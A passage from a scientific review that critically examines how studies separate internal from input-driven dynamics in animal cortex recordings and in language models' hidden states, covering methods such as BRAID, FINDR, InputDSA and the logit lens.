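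BRAID trains two models together. A predictor estimates the present state and keeps correcting it with new neural measurements. A generative model then carries this state forward without new measurements, using only the input. A linear example shows why both are needed. Suppose the true gain is 0.9 and the predictor corrects its estimate x̂ by 40% of the difference between the measured and the expected activity:

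x̂(t+1) = 0.9 x̂(t) + 0.4 [y(t) − x̂(t)] + u(t) = 0.5 x̂(t) + 0.4 y(t) + u(t)

The predictor's own recurrent weight of 0.5 should not be taken as the internal persistence, because the predictor gets part of its information about the state from the new measurement. In a linear model, the true gain can be calculated from the predictor, but no general formula exists for nonlinear models. BRAID therefore learns the generative model from forecasts several steps ahead, which no new measurements correct. For the monkey recordings, it trained on forecasts of 1, 2, 4 and 8 steps.

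The researchers tested BRAID on three kinds of simulated nonlinear system, with ten random examples of each. Its eigenvalue errors were smaller than those of IPSID, a linear version of BRAID, and DPAD, a nonlinear method without an input. For systems whose behaviour followed a spiral function of the state, BRAID's typical error was about 4% of the size of the eigenvalues, compared with about 116% without the separate generative model.

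The internal dynamics were linear in all three kinds of system, because otherwise A would have had no fixed eigenvalues to recover. In two of them, the relation between state and behaviour was nonlinear, and in the third, the effect of the input was nonlinear. The tests therefore don't show that BRAID can recover nonlinear internal dynamics. In the first two, a suitable linear subspace method could also have found the eigenvalues from neural activity and input alone, since the equations relating these were linear. IPSID had trouble because it uses behaviour to choose the state.

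On recordings from monkey I, the researchers compared forecasts 200 milliseconds ahead. The table gives the correlations between forecast and measurement, for models with 16 and 64 state variables:

| Model | Movement, 16 | Movement, 64 | Neural activity, 16 | Neural activity, 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear BRAID, with input | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| DPAD, nonlinear, no input | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
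| BRAID, nonlinear, with input | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.41 |

With 16 state variables, the linear model given the target's position predicted movement better than the nonlinear model without it. This may be partly because models with an input also receive the target's position during the 200 milliseconds they are predicting.

The linear model with 16 state variables explained 58% of the movement variance and BRAID explained 67%, so BRAID recovered about a fifth of what the linear model had left unexplained. Using four times as many neurons improved BRAID's movement forecasts by about the same amount. For neural activity, the nonlinear model had a clear advantage with 16 state variables but only a small one with 64, so a larger linear model can make up for much of the missing nonlinearity.

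The location of the nonlinearity matters more for the estimates of A. BRAID did best when the mappings from the state to neural activity and behaviour were nonlinear and the internal dynamics remained linear. Making only the internal dynamics nonlinear improved the neural forecasts, but lowered the correlation for movement from 0.75 to 0.71. These results give no strong reason to reject linear internal dynamics for this task, but they don't prove that the dynamics are linear, because a nonlinear mapping can supply coordinates in which a nonlinear system looks linear. The results also come from one monkey making one kind of movement.

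### What the fit still counts as internal

IPSID and BRAID remove the effects of the target, but the target is only part of what motor cortex receives. According to Medical Xpress (2019), the thalamus receives visual signals, information about where the arm is, motor commands from elsewhere in the brain, and predictions of the movement to come. If unmeasured, any of these can affect the fitted A and inflate the autonomous share. Vahidi and colleagues acknowledge that their method separates internal dynamics only from measured inputs.

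Signals from the limb show how large the effect can be. Let c be the activity of a cortical population, l the state of the arm and u the target:

c(t+1) = 0.3 c(t) − 0.4 l(t) + u(t)

l(t+1) = 0.4 c(t) + 0.9 l(t)

Neither the cortical population nor the arm has a rhythm on its own. Cortex alone keeps 30% of its activity from one 50-millisecond step to the next, which is a time constant of 42 milliseconds. But cortex moves the arm, and the arm sends signals back to cortex. Together they have the eigenvalues 0.6 ± 0.26i, which correspond to a rotation at 1.3 Hz with a time constant of 119 milliseconds. A subspace method given only the cortical activity and the target would find this rotation, because it reconstructs any hidden state that helps predict the recording. Its estimate would be correct for the loop of cortex and arm but not for cortex alone.

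Adding the arm's position and velocity as inputs would address this in principle. But IPSID already uses them as the behaviour for choosing the state, and they depend on earlier cortical activity, so the model would contain a closed loop.

Removing the limb's signals is another option. *Somatosensory input drives membrane potential dynamics in motor cortex during voluntary limb movement*, a conference poster from the Max Delbrück Center, reports recordings from single neurons in the motor cortex of mice whose forelimb sensory nerves had been cut. The mice could still reach, but their movements were slower and lasted longer. The changes in cortical state were "centrally generated", so signals from the forelimb cannot be their only source. However, "central" includes the thalamus and the rest of the brain as well as motor cortex.

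The thalamic experiments could help separate these remaining sources. If an experimenter silences the thalamus briefly at random times, the timing is independent of cortical activity, so the silencing provides the outside disturbance needed for estimation in a closed loop. Recording both areas would show how strongly thalamic activity affects the next cortical state. The speed at which cortical activity fades during the silencing would show how much persistence remains without thalamic input, though the silencing might also make cortical neurons less responsive. A model cannot get this information from the targets on a screen, however accurately it accounts for them.

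## Results on decisions in the brain

Prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, helps animals respond differently to the same stimulus when the rules change. *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics* (Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani, 2024) analysed recordings from two monkeys that watched moving coloured dots for 750 milliseconds. The monkeys had to report the overall direction of motion in one context and the overall colour in the other, ignoring the irrelevant feature each time. The context could change the signal that reaches prefrontal cortex (a change in B), or it could change how prefrontal cortex processes the same signal (a change in A).

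The researchers fitted linear models in which context changes either the recurrence (A) or the input (B), and tested them on held-out task conditions. The two kinds of model predicted the activity about equally well. Letting context change both A and B brought no improvement, but letting it change only the starting state made the predictions much worse. So context must change the recurrence or the input, but these recordings can't show which. A much more flexible model had little or no advantage over the linear ones, so a poor fit doesn't explain the ambiguity.

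A system with one state variable shows why the two explanations are hard to separate. With a gain of 0.9, an input weight of 1 and a constant input of 1, the state settles at 10. Lowering either the gain to 0.5 or the input weight to 0.2 makes it settle at 2, but at different speeds. Starting from zero, the state reaches 1.75 after three steps with the lower gain and only 0.54 with the lower input weight. An experimenter who knew that the input was constant could use this difference to tell the two changes apart. But Soldado-Magraner and colleagues had to infer the inputs from the recordings, and they allowed each input to vary over time and to have several dimensions. Such an input can account for much of the difference in speed. They also penalised strong inputs, because otherwise inputs alone could have accounted for all the activity.

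More recordings from prefrontal cortex alone may not settle the question. But under the model with changing inputs, attention would have to alter the signals in sensory areas by a particular amount, and researchers could look for that change. *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions* reports the same ambiguity in its own data and suggests recording from large populations simultaneously and using newer fitting methods such as FINDR, which Luo and colleagues used for the click task.

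### Using the differences between trials

Soldado-Magraner and colleagues combined neurons from different recording sessions, so they could only model average responses. Simultaneous recordings also show how the whole population's activity differs from one repetition of a condition to the next. In *Residual dynamics resolves recurrent contributions to neural computation*, Galgali, Sahani and Mante (2023) used these differences, which they call residuals, to study recurrence.

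In the linear model, the state on trial k follows

x_k(t+1) = A x_k(t) + B u(t) + w_k(t)

Averaging over many trials and subtracting the average from each trial leaves

r_k(t+1) = A r_k(t) + w_k(t)

where r_k is the residual. The input has disappeared from the equation, although nobody had to measure it. This works only if the input is the same on every repetition. If another brain area sends a slow signal that varies between trials, the variation stays in the residuals and can raise the estimated persistence, like any missing slow input.

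*Residual dynamics resolves recurrent contributions to neural computation* examines prefrontal cortex activity in monkeys that reported their decisions with eye movements. It finds that the recurrent dynamics changed over time but were always stable, so small deviations from the average trajectory faded. The average activity also rotated strongly during the eye movements, and the researchers suggest that input from upstream areas drove this rotation. In motor cortex, a fit to average activity could not rule out that input drove the rotation there too.

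Mante points out in a seminar abstract that residual dynamics also predict how a population should respond to small perturbations. An experimenter could test this by stimulating the population and measuring how quickly the effect fades.

In the click task, the input doesn't cancel because no two trials have the same clicks. But the clicks are known, so a model can include them instead.

### Two phases of a decision

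Luo and colleagues fitted such a model with FINDR (flow field inference from neural data using deep recurrent networks). FINDR uses a few numbers, z, to describe the decision-related part of the activity, and two were enough for these recordings. A neural network learns how z changes over each 10-millisecond step, with or without a click. Each neuron's firing rate depends on a weighted sum of the numbers in z. FINDR receives the spikes and the click times but not the rat's choice.

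To compare internal and input-driven motion, the researchers weighted the push from each click by how often clicks occurred. The two loudspeakers together played 40 clicks per second, so a 10-millisecond step contained on average 0.2 clicks from each side. The comparison therefore depends on the stimulus as well as the brain. Halving the click rate would roughly halve the average input speed, even if the neurons responded to each click in the same way.

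Early in the trial, z hardly moved without clicks. Left and right clicks pushed it in opposite directions along one axis, and for about the first 330 milliseconds the average trajectories were nearly straight. Later the internal dynamics became faster than the input-driven ones and carried z in a different direction, so the trajectories curved. Luo and colleagues call the first direction the evidence accumulation axis and the second the decision commitment axis.

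The researchers recorded 115 sessions from 12 rats, but this comparison of speeds uses only the 27 sessions with enough neurons and trials and accurate enough behaviour. Two dimensions fitted significantly better than one in 21 of the 27. The pattern was consistent across these sessions and did not depend on how they initialised the networks or divided the data.

FINDR also predicted the neurons' average responses better than a restricted version that could only represent three existing theories, in which internal dynamics pull the activity back toward a line throughout the decision. In the rats, the internal dynamics were slow in both directions at first, and the starting point was unstable, so a small lean to one side tended to grow by itself. Galgali and colleagues found only stable dynamics in monkeys. The animals, tasks and methods all differ, so the results need not contradict each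 other, but we can't yet assume that all frontal areas make decisions in the same way.

### Estimating when a rat commits

FINDR shows that the dynamics change, but a simpler model gives the moment of change on individual trials. In this model, a single number z adds up the clicks:

z(t+1) = z(t) + u(t) + η(t) as long as −θ < z(t) < θ

Here u(t) is the effect of the clicks in that step, with right clicks positive and left clicks negative, η(t) is noise, and θ is a bound. When z reaches θ or −θ, it stays there, and later clicks have no effect. Psychologists have long used this drift diffusion model to describe choices. Luo and colleagues extended it by giving every neuron two weights, one that links its firing rate to z before z reaches the bound and one that links them afterwards. The population's activity can therefore change direction abruptly at the bound.

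The model was fitted to spikes and choices together. The commitment time is the time step at which the probability that z has reached a bound exceeds 0.8, given the clicks, spikes and choice on that trial. About 35% of the 55,057 trials had a commitment time. These times varied widely relative to the start and end of the sound and to the rat's movement, and could precede the movement by a second or more.

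If a rat has made up its mind, later clicks should no longer influence its choice. To test this, the researchers selected the 9,397 trials in which the sound played for at least 200 milliseconds before and after the estimated commitment. They used logistic regression to measure how strongly clicks at different moments influenced the choice. The influence fell abruptly to zero at the commitment time. When they aligned the same kind of analysis to the start of the sound, they saw only a smooth curve, because the commitment came at a different moment on each trial.

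This is good evidence that the estimated commitment time is related to the decision. The evidence isn't fully independent, because the model also used the clicks and the choice to estimate the time. A run of left clicks before a left choice makes the model more likely to place the commitment just after the run, which would by itself make clicks before the commitment look more influential. For comparison, the researchers shuffled the commitment times between trials, but this removes the link between clicks and commitment times along with any real effect. The spikes must contribute a lot to the estimates, because estimates without them were far less precise. Estimating the time from spikes alone would show how much of the drop in the clicks' influence remains.

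The model also correctly predicted that rats would be less accurate on trials without a detected commitment, and that commitments would be easier to detect when the evidence was strong. But it predicted more detectable commitments than the researchers found. Analyses that use the detected commitment times therefore describe about a third of all trials, with easier decisions overrepresented.

### InputDSA before and after commitment

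Huang and colleagues applied InputDSA to the four rats with more than 20 sessions each. They fitted A and B separately before and after commitment and found that internal activity decayed more slowly afterwards. The average effect of the internal dynamics grew and that of the clicks shrank. The directions along which each operator acted also changed, as one would expect if the population's activity reorganises at commitment.

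They measured decay by ranking the eigenvalues of A by size and calculating how steeply they fell from largest to smallest, rather than by using the dominant eigenvalue. For example, the eigenvalues 0.90, 0.45 and 0.30 fall more steeply than 0.90, 0.64 and 0.52. More activity persists in the second case, but the slowest pattern decays at the same rate in both. A flatter series can therefore occur with or without a rise in the dominant eigenvalue.

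A figure caption in Huang and colleagues describes the commitment time as the point where the average trajectory curves most. Luo and colleagues use that point only to separate early from late periods in the FINDR analysis, and they estimate the commitment time separately for each trial. The difference matters because an average over trials with different commitment times can curve smoothly even if every trial changes abruptly.

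The 250-millisecond smoothing of the spike counts is a larger concern. If activity jumps to a new level at commitment and stays there, the smoothed activity has completed only 68% of the jump after 250 milliseconds and 95% after 500. Smoothing turns the sudden change into a slow ramp that falls entirely after commitment. In a linear fit, this ramp could look like slow internal dynamics that begin at commitment. Although the smoothing is the same in both periods, it can create a difference between them when activity changes abruptly. Repeating the analysis with a much narrower kernel would show whether it did.

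### The rise in the dominant eigenvalue

Thornhill's analysis in *The Internal Dynamics of Decisions* covers all 12 rats and 115 sessions, and fits A with N4SID in 200-millisecond windows. The dominant eigenvalue was about 0.90 before commitment and about 0.93 by 250 milliseconds after it. For the main test, Thornhill compared a window centred 150 milliseconds before commitment with one centred 200 milliseconds after it:

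| Summary | Rise in the eigenvalue | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Median over sessions | +0.016 | Positive in 75 of 115 sessions, p = 0.00002 |
| Mean, resampling rats and then their sessions | not stated | 95% interval from +0.005 to +0.044 |
| Mixed model that allows for differences between rats | +0.031 | 95% interval from −0.007 to +0.070 |
| Median over sessions, aligned to the start of the sound | +0.002 | p = 0.095 |

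The p-value in the first row is calculated as if every session were independent, although sessions from the same rat come from the same brain and probe position. The next two rows account for this, and zero is a plausible value in only one of them. Six of the 12 rats contributed three sessions or fewer, so the data give little information about how much rats differ. The average change was positive in ten of the 12. A rise is more likely than not, but the recordings don't establish how general it is.

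It is also uncertain whether the rise is specific to commitment or would occur at any time during the sound. In 68 sessions, it was larger when the data were aligned to commitment than when they were aligned to the start of the sound (p = 0.027), but the interval for this difference included zero when Thornhill resampled whole rats. The gap between the windows was also longer around commitment (350 milliseconds) than after the start of the sound (250 milliseconds), so a slow change throughout the trial would have had more time to appear around commitment. Thornhill describes the link to commitment as "supported, not established", which seems right.

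The size of the rise also depends on the choice of windows, and ranged from +0.005 to +0.021 across nine combinations. Windows closer to the commitment gave smaller and less consistent results.

The absolute values are harder to interpret. Luo and colleagues found an unstable starting point in the same rats, which corresponds to an eigenvalue above 1. An eigenvalue of 0.90 instead describes activity that fades. Both results can be correct because a linear fit averages over a whole stretch of the decision, but the mismatch is another reason not to rely on the absolute values.

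A rising eigenvalue, meaning slower decay, doesn't obviously follow from the drift diffusion model. In that model, z keeps its full value from one step to the next both before and after it reaches the bound, but it adds the clicks only before. A regression of z on its past and the clicks would therefore give a gain of 1 in both periods, and only the input weight would fall, from 1 to 0. The slower decay is a separate observation, not a direct measurement of the change that defines commitment.

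One possible explanation for the rise is that the pattern representing the choice becomes stronger relative to the noise. In an ordinary regression, a true gain of 1 appears as 0.90 if noise makes up 10% of the measured variance, and as 0.93 if it makes up 7%. But plain DMD should then have shown the rise too, and Thornhill found its estimates flat and noisy. The weakening response to clicks, discussed earlier, remains another possible explanation.

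### Why the input share went up

Huang and colleagues found that inputs had weaker effects after commitment, but Thornhill found a higher input share after commitment (0.074) than before it (0.055). The share peaked about 75 milliseconds after commitment and then declined. This apparent contradiction may arise because the two analyses used different inputs.

Once a rat ignores the clicks, the click counts that Huang and colleagues used should predict almost nothing. But Thornhill's running difference remains correlated with the rat's choice long after the clicks have lost their influence. Suppose the choice explains 20% of the variance in the population's activity and has a correlation of 0.6 with the running difference. The input share is then 0.6² × 0.20 = 0.072, even if new clicks have no effect on the population.

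The input share can therefore rise because the population represents the choice more strongly. A test of whether clicks still affect the activity should use only clicks that arrive after commitment.

### Three analyses of one dataset

The published analyses agree that internal dynamics matter more after commitment:

| Analysis | Data | Time step | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues, FINDR | 27 sessions | 10 ms | Internal motion becomes faster than input-driven motion |
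| Huang and colleagues | 4 rats | 50 ms | Slower internal decay, weaker effect of clicks |
| Thornhill | 12 rats, 115 sessions | 25 ms | Higher dominant eigenvalue |

This agreement is weaker evidence than three separate experiments would provide. If these rats had an unusual strategy, or if an unrecorded brain area sent a signal at commitment, all three analyses would contain the same error. The two later analyses also rely on the commitment times that Luo and colleagues inferred from the same spikes, and Thornhill uses the type of estimator that Huang and colleagues introduced for this purpose. Thornhill describes the result as a confirmation that builds on their work, not an independent discovery.

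The shared commitment times could produce part of the effect. Luo and colleagues' model is most likely to detect a commitment where the activity starts to look like a fixed choice, so the period after a detected commitment is likely to contain stable activity simply because of how the model selects it. One could measure this bias by simulating a population whose internal operator never changes, estimating commitment times from its spikes, and comparing the eigenvalues before and after those times.

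The agreement among the three analyses shows that the result doesn't depend on one fitting method. FINDR is nonlinear and didn't use the commitment times, while the other two analyses are based on linear subspace identification. Luo and colleagues also compared FINDR's estimates of the motion with direct averages from smoothed spike trains, which don't require a dynamical model.

New recordings would be stronger evidence. Thornhill cites Bondy and colleagues (2026), who found that evidence had less influence after commitment in separate recordings from the same task, although some of these researchers had also worked on the original study. Thornhill also cites a circuit model by Monsalve-Mercado and colleagues (2025), based on monkey parietal cortex, in which commitment is a transition from sensory-driven to circuit-driven dynamics.

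### Inference in orbitofrontal and entorhinal cortex

Thornhill's preprint uses its other brain recordings to examine whether activity becomes more autonomous when an animal has to infer something it cannot observe.

In the first dataset, rats decided whether to wait for an offered reward. The task had hidden states that affected the rewards and changed without a signal, so the rats had to infer the current state from recent offers. Thornhill analysed 164 sessions of orbitofrontal cortex recordings from 31 rats. The input share was 0.10 and the autonomous share was 0.73.

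Inference trials were the first ten after a hidden change or the start of the session. Control trials came at least 20 trials after a change. Thornhill also matched the offered rewards between the two groups, because reward size alone could affect the activity. Matching roughly halved the difference, but the autonomous share was still higher during inference, with a median rise of 0.0089 and an increase in 107 of 164 sessions and 24 of 31 rats.

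This effect is consistent but tiny, about 1% of the autonomous share. The dominant eigenvalue also rose by 0.0041, but in only 19 of the 31 rats, which is close to chance. The input share fell by 0.0023. Even if all of that variance had moved from the input to the past state, it would explain only about a quarter of the rise in the autonomous share.

The two groups of trials differ in more than inference. Rats are likely to be thirstier and more alert at the start of a session than later on. Such a slow change could make activity more predictable from its own past without any inference. Leaving out the early trials of each session would be a simple check.

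The evidence from entorhinal cortex, an area involved in navigation, is weaker. Two monkeys moved mentally between landmarks that were either visible or hidden, and Thornhill analysed 14 sessions. The autonomous share was higher by a median of 0.035 when the landmarks were hidden, and it rose in ten of the sessions. The planned one-sided test gave p = 0.045, but a two-sided test gives 0.091. The dominant eigenvalue did not differ between the two conditions.

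The landmarks are also an input, but the model includes only the start of the movement and the number of steps. The response to anything the monkey sees is therefore counted as noise or as internal dynamics. If the response to the landmarks was brief and irregular, hiding them would raise the autonomous share even if the internal dynamics stayed the same. The input share was almost the same in both conditions, but this doesn't rule out the effect because the input share doesn't include the landmarks.

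### Tests that found no commitment signal

Thornhill also looked for commitment in orbitofrontal cortex, with predictions specified in advance. Rats that are more confident of a reward should wait longer before giving up, so the autonomous share might differ between long and short waits. The share didn't differ significantly between them (median difference 0.0012 over 113 sessions, p = 0.71), or between trials on which the rats committed to waiting for the reward and trials on which they gave up (difference −0.0014 over 170 sessions, p = 0.75).

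The dominant eigenvalue did not differ significantly across sessions in either comparison. Between long and short waits, however, it differed in the opposite direction from the one predicted in 21 of 28 rats. With this many tests, one such result could easily be chance, but it doesn't support the hypothesis.

In a third test, how long the rats waited had practically no correlation with how much of the population's activity followed its leading pattern (−0.003 over 9,106 trials on which the rats gave up).

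These results limit how far the commitment finding extends, but they don't contradict it. Orbitofrontal cortex may not take part in commitment the way the recorded frontal and striatal areas do. The tests also had no commitment time for each trial, and averaging across trials can hide a brief change that occurs at a different moment in each one. Applying the same averaged measure to the click recordings would help separate these explanations. If it missed the change there too, the measure would be the likely problem.

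### What two task signals leave out

In every dataset, Thornhill finds that cortex is autonomous-dominated. The input consists of only two signals from the task, and they explain little of the activity:

| Recording | Input share | Autonomous share | Explained by neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rat orbitofrontal cortex | 0.10 | 0.73 | about 0.17 |
| Rat frontal cortex and striatum | below 0.08 | about 0.27 | about 0.65 or more |
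| Monkey entorhinal cortex | 0.002 | 0.24 | about 0.76 |

Entorhinal cortex is labeled internally driven almost automatically, because the input explains only 0.2% of the variance and any past state that predicts a little of the next one will explain more. The result shows that these two input signals poorly describe what drives the area, but it shows little about how much of its activity the area generates itself.

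The orbitofrontal result looks stronger, and Thornhill tested it by expanding the input from two signals to eight. In a cross-validated analysis, this raised the input share from 0.086 to 0.138, and the autonomous share stayed above 0.66. But all eight signals were functions of time and the offered value, and contained no information about the rat's movements, its alertness or the activity of other brain areas. As in the earlier example of a copied signal, an unrecorded input could produce the whole autonomous share of 0.73 if its neighbouring values were correlated at about 0.85.

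For the click task, even the original recordings leave out much of the decision network. Luo and colleagues studied six frontal and striatal regions, but recorded from only two or three of them in each rat. In a rat with a probe in motor cortex and striatum, signals from the other frontal regions are external inputs that no model received. The regions also behaved differently, so some of the differences between rats may be differences between regions. Neurons in medial prefrontal cortex were more involved in accumulating evidence, while those in the frontal orienting fields, an area that helps direct head turns, were about equally involved before and after commitment.

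FINDR has this limitation too. It counts all activity changes without a click as autonomous, including the effects of unrecorded inputs that depend on the state of the decision. Luo and colleagues suggest that a signal from the midbrain might trigger the change at commitment, because such a signal reorganises motor cortex activity in mice after a cue to move. If they are right, the phase that all three analyses describe as internally driven begins with an input from outside the recorded population. Recording the midbrain and frontal cortex together, and briefly silencing the midbrain at random times during the clicks, would show whether frontal cortex can make this change by itself.

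## Results on language models and other artificial networks

Researchers know a language model's entire input and can read its hidden states without measurement noise, whereas they can't record everything that reaches a brain area. *The Internal Dynamics of Decisions* compares cortex with five language models: Qwen2.5 (1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters), Llama-3.1 (8 billion) and Gemma-2 (9 billion).

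The models read 40 statements, half of them true, that each connect two facts through something the statement doesn't name. A made-up example is "The capital of the country where sushi comes from is Tokyo", which a reader can check only by thinking of Japan. For the Qwen models, a length filter reduced the 40 to 34. The 40 control statements had similar length and vocabulary but needed no intermediate step. The models only had to read the statements in this test, so the task didn't require them to work out the missing step.

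As described earlier, Thornhill used the hidden states at the last 12 token positions as the state and eight components of the embeddings as the input. Averaged over the six depths and both kinds of statement, the input shares were, from highest to lowest:

| Model | Input share |
|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.51 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.48 |

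The autonomous shares lay between 0.26 and 0.33. All five models therefore count as input-dominated, while every cortical recording was autonomous-dominated.

But the cortical analyses used only two input signals, and the models had eight. In the second version of the preprint, Thornhill varied this number for two of the models and for rat orbitofrontal cortex, and measured the input shares on held-out data:

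| System | Two input components | Eight input components |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.19 | 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.20 | 0.58 |
| Rat orbitofrontal cortex | 0.086 | 0.138 |

With two input components, both models become autonomous-dominated, like cortex. With eight for both the models and cortex, the models are input-dominated again and cortex is not. Thornhill therefore no longer calls the difference categorical. In the talk abstract *Brain, or AI model?*, Thornhill warns that the obvious way of comparing brains with AI creates a confound that looks like a finding, and the number of input components is a good example.

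The check excluded Qwen2.5-7B because its saved data were unusable, and the other two models were not re-examined. The check was also limited to eight components because Thornhill had not kept the raw hidden states.

### Why eight components are not always equal

Using eight components for both orbitofrontal cortex and a language model doesn't equalize the information in them. The signals for orbitofrontal cortex are all functions of time and the offered value, whereas those for the language model are components of the text it actually receives.

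Suppose two identical populations each have a gain of 0.6 and receive eight independent signals of equal strength. One researcher records all eight signals sent to the first population and finds an input share of 0.64 and an autonomous share of 0.36. Another records only one of the signals sent to the second population and builds seven more inputs from it, such as its square and its cube. This regression also has eight inputs, but if the population responds linearly, the input share is only 0.08, while the autonomous share is still 0.36. The first population therefore counts as input-dominated and the identical second one as autonomous-dominated.

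The models and cortex may differ in this way. The models' autonomous shares, 0.26 to 0.33, are close to those of the rat frontal and striatal recordings (0.27) and monkey entorhinal cortex (0.24). These two recordings are labeled differently from the models entirely because their input shares differ, and the input share depends on how much of the input the researcher knows. Only orbitofrontal cortex, at 0.73, has a much larger autonomous share than the models.

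The text determines every hidden state of a language model, so a sufficiently flexible regression on all the preceding tokens would explain all the variance and leave an autonomous share of zero. The measured share is about 0.3 because the regression is linear, uses eight components and looks back only one step. Under these limits, the past hidden state improves the prediction because it contains information about earlier tokens. Because a system with no direct path from one state to the next can have an autonomous share of 0.3, a share of this size in cortex is weak evidence of internal dynamics.

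The preprint doesn't state whether one regression covers all the statements or each statement has its own. It probably used a single regression, because separate fits would give an input share of about 0.80 even for random inputs, far above the reported values. The analysis code should settle this, although the deposited script for the balance analysis is a reimplementation of the original run.

It is also unclear whether the input is the embedding at the predicted position or at the one before. Thornhill's formula and the algorithm that Huang and colleagues describe both predict each state from the input one step earlier. If the code follows the formula, the regression uses the preceding token, which could still explain half of the variance because text is predictable (for example, "capital" often precedes "of"). Part of the variance attributed to the input would then reflect regularities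 in the statements rather than an effect of one token on the next state.

### Statements that require inference

In rat orbitofrontal cortex, the autonomous share was slightly higher when the animal had to infer a hidden state. Thornhill looked for the same change in the models by comparing the two-step statements with the control statements. In three models (Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma), the share at the deepest of the six depths was instead 0.07 to 0.10 lower for the two-step statements, and the 95% intervals excluded zero. The share did not rise in Qwen2.5-1.5B either.

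Llama was the exception. Its autonomous share rose at all six depths, by 0.038 on average. The intervals excluded zero at the shallower depths, and the rise was only 0.002 at the deepest. Llama still counts as input-dominated, but its average rise was about four times the 0.0089 found in the rats. Thornhill sensibly avoids comparing effect sizes between brains and models, but the share rose in both the rats and Llama. If the rats' result means that cortex uses more internal dynamics for inference, it is hard to see why the same measure should mean something else in Llama.

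The falls in autonomous share in the other models may be weak evidence about their internal dynamics. In all four, the input share rose for the two-step statements, by 0.03 to 0.19 depending on the model and depth. As shown earlier, a stronger response to input can lower the autonomous share even if the internal dynamics stay the same. Thornhill acknowledges that this sensitivity to input strength could account for the negative results. Matching statements by length and vocabulary doesn't prevent this problem, because word order also affects how well one token predicts the next state.

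### Following an answer through the layers

The click recordings have an estimated commitment time for each trial, and Thornhill looked for a comparable point inside a forward pass. Thornhill used the logit lens, which applies the model's output stage to the hidden state of an earlier layer to get the token the model would predict if it stopped there. The "commit layer" is the first layer at which the correct answer ranks first.

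This happened for 16 of 20 true statements in Llama, at layers 20 to 28 of 32, but for only 7 in Qwen2.5-7B, at layers 24 to 27 of 28. The logit lens gives the model's actual prediction at the last layer, so Qwen never predicted the expected answer in the other 13 cases. The median was layer 25 in both models. The answer therefore tends to appear a few layers before the output, although a different way of reading the hidden states might find it earlier.

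The first version of the preprint included the false statements and assigned the last layer as the commit layer for statements whose answer never ranked first. The second version corrects this, but Thornhill did not recalculate the eigenvalues around the corrected commit layers, so the eigenvalues are available only by depth. They were mostly near or above 1, with one isolated peak in Qwen2.5-7B, and showed no clear rise like the one in the rats.

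The architecture alone would produce values near 1. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) explains that each part of a transformer adds its result to a vector that runs through all the layers, called the residual stream. If a layer adds a vector one tenth as large as the current one and unrelated to it, regressing the new vector on the old one gives a coefficient of 1 and explains 99% of the variance. The old vector persists because the layer adds to it instead of replacing it, so its persistence doesn't show that the model is holding on to a decision.

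Razzhigaev and colleagues (2024) also found that a linear map aligned adjacent layers almost perfectly, according to *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces* (2026). That paper builds on the finding by fitting a linear operator to the changes between layers for each topic and using the operator's dominant patterns as a fingerprint of the topic. The fingerprints only have to differ between topics, so they can be useful even if the operator's eigenvalues don't measure persistence.

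A single operator fitted to all layers averages over layers with different weights. *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge* (2026) avoids this by letting the linear model change from layer to layer and from prompt to prompt. Its state is the hidden state at the last token, reduced to fewer dimensions. The fitted model predicts how the output would respond if a researcher added a vector at a particular layer, and researchers can test this prediction directly by adding the vector. Predicting the effects of interventions is a better use of a linear model across layers than inferring persistence.

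*Transformer Dynamics* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2025) describes the residual stream without separating input from internal dynamics. It reports that single units change smoothly from layer to layer and that the changes grow with depth. In the lower layers, the activity behaves as if an attractor were pulling it toward a particular region. This doesn't require loops, because a series of different layers can each correct small deviations in the same direction. Thornhill notes that a feedforward stack can converge on a fixed point this way.

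### Looking for commitment in generated text

Time has a clearer meaning when a model generates text. *Chaos in reason* (2026) distinguishes a "horizontal" trajectory, which follows the newest token at a fixed layer from one generation step to the next, from a "vertical" trajectory through the layers. Only the horizontal trajectory includes the loop in which generated text is fed back as input, so a change like the one in the rats could in principle appear in that trajectory.

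Thornhill gave each model statements missing their last word, planning to compare the dominant eigenvalue before and after the model produced that word. The first test centred the comparison on the first generated token, but that token was the expected answer in only 5 to 13 of 40 cases. A second test centred it on the answer wherever it appeared among the first eight tokens. Four models then had 14 to 16 usable cases each, but Gemma had only six, too few to test.

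None of the 54 comparisons across models and depths showed a significant rise, and the lowest p-value was 0.07. Most of the estimated changes were positive, but their 95% intervals were 0.5 to 2.9 wide, far wider than the 0.016 rise in the rats. Two stable eigenvalues can't differ by more than 1 in either direction, so the widest intervals are wider than the full range of possible changes, which is 2.

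Even the narrowest interval has a margin of 0.25 on either side, about 16 times the rise in the rats, so the result is compatible with no change, a change like the one in the rats, or a much larger one. Intervals shrink with the square root of the number of cases, so detecting a rise that small would take roughly 250 times as many cases. More cases would not remove the bias that arises because the model's own text is its input.

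The point where the answer appears in the text may also be the wrong one to examine. Thornhill cites Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), who could often decode a model's final answer from its hidden states before it had written any of its reasoning. Their tests included four of Thornhill's five models. If the answer is already determined before the model starts writing, both halves of the comparison come after that point.

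The tasks also differ in that a rat has to hold its choice until it can move, whereas a model doesn't need to keep a short answer once it has written it. A model might need to preserve a decision during a long chain of reasoning, but Thornhill didn't test this.

### Recurrent and feedforward networks on the same task

Cortex and language models differ in their tasks, their inputs and what they do with a decision, so comparing them cannot show that recurrence causes a difference in their dynamics. Thornhill therefore also trained small networks with and without recurrence on the same click task.

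Three designs were recurrent: a simple recurrent network, a gated recurrent unit (GRU) and a long short-term memory network (LSTM). The last two have extra controls over what they keep and forget. The feedforward designs were a multilayer perceptron that takes a fixed window of recent input, a convolutional network over time, and a small transformer that uses only past input. Thornhill trained each design from six random starting points and then repeated everything with six more.

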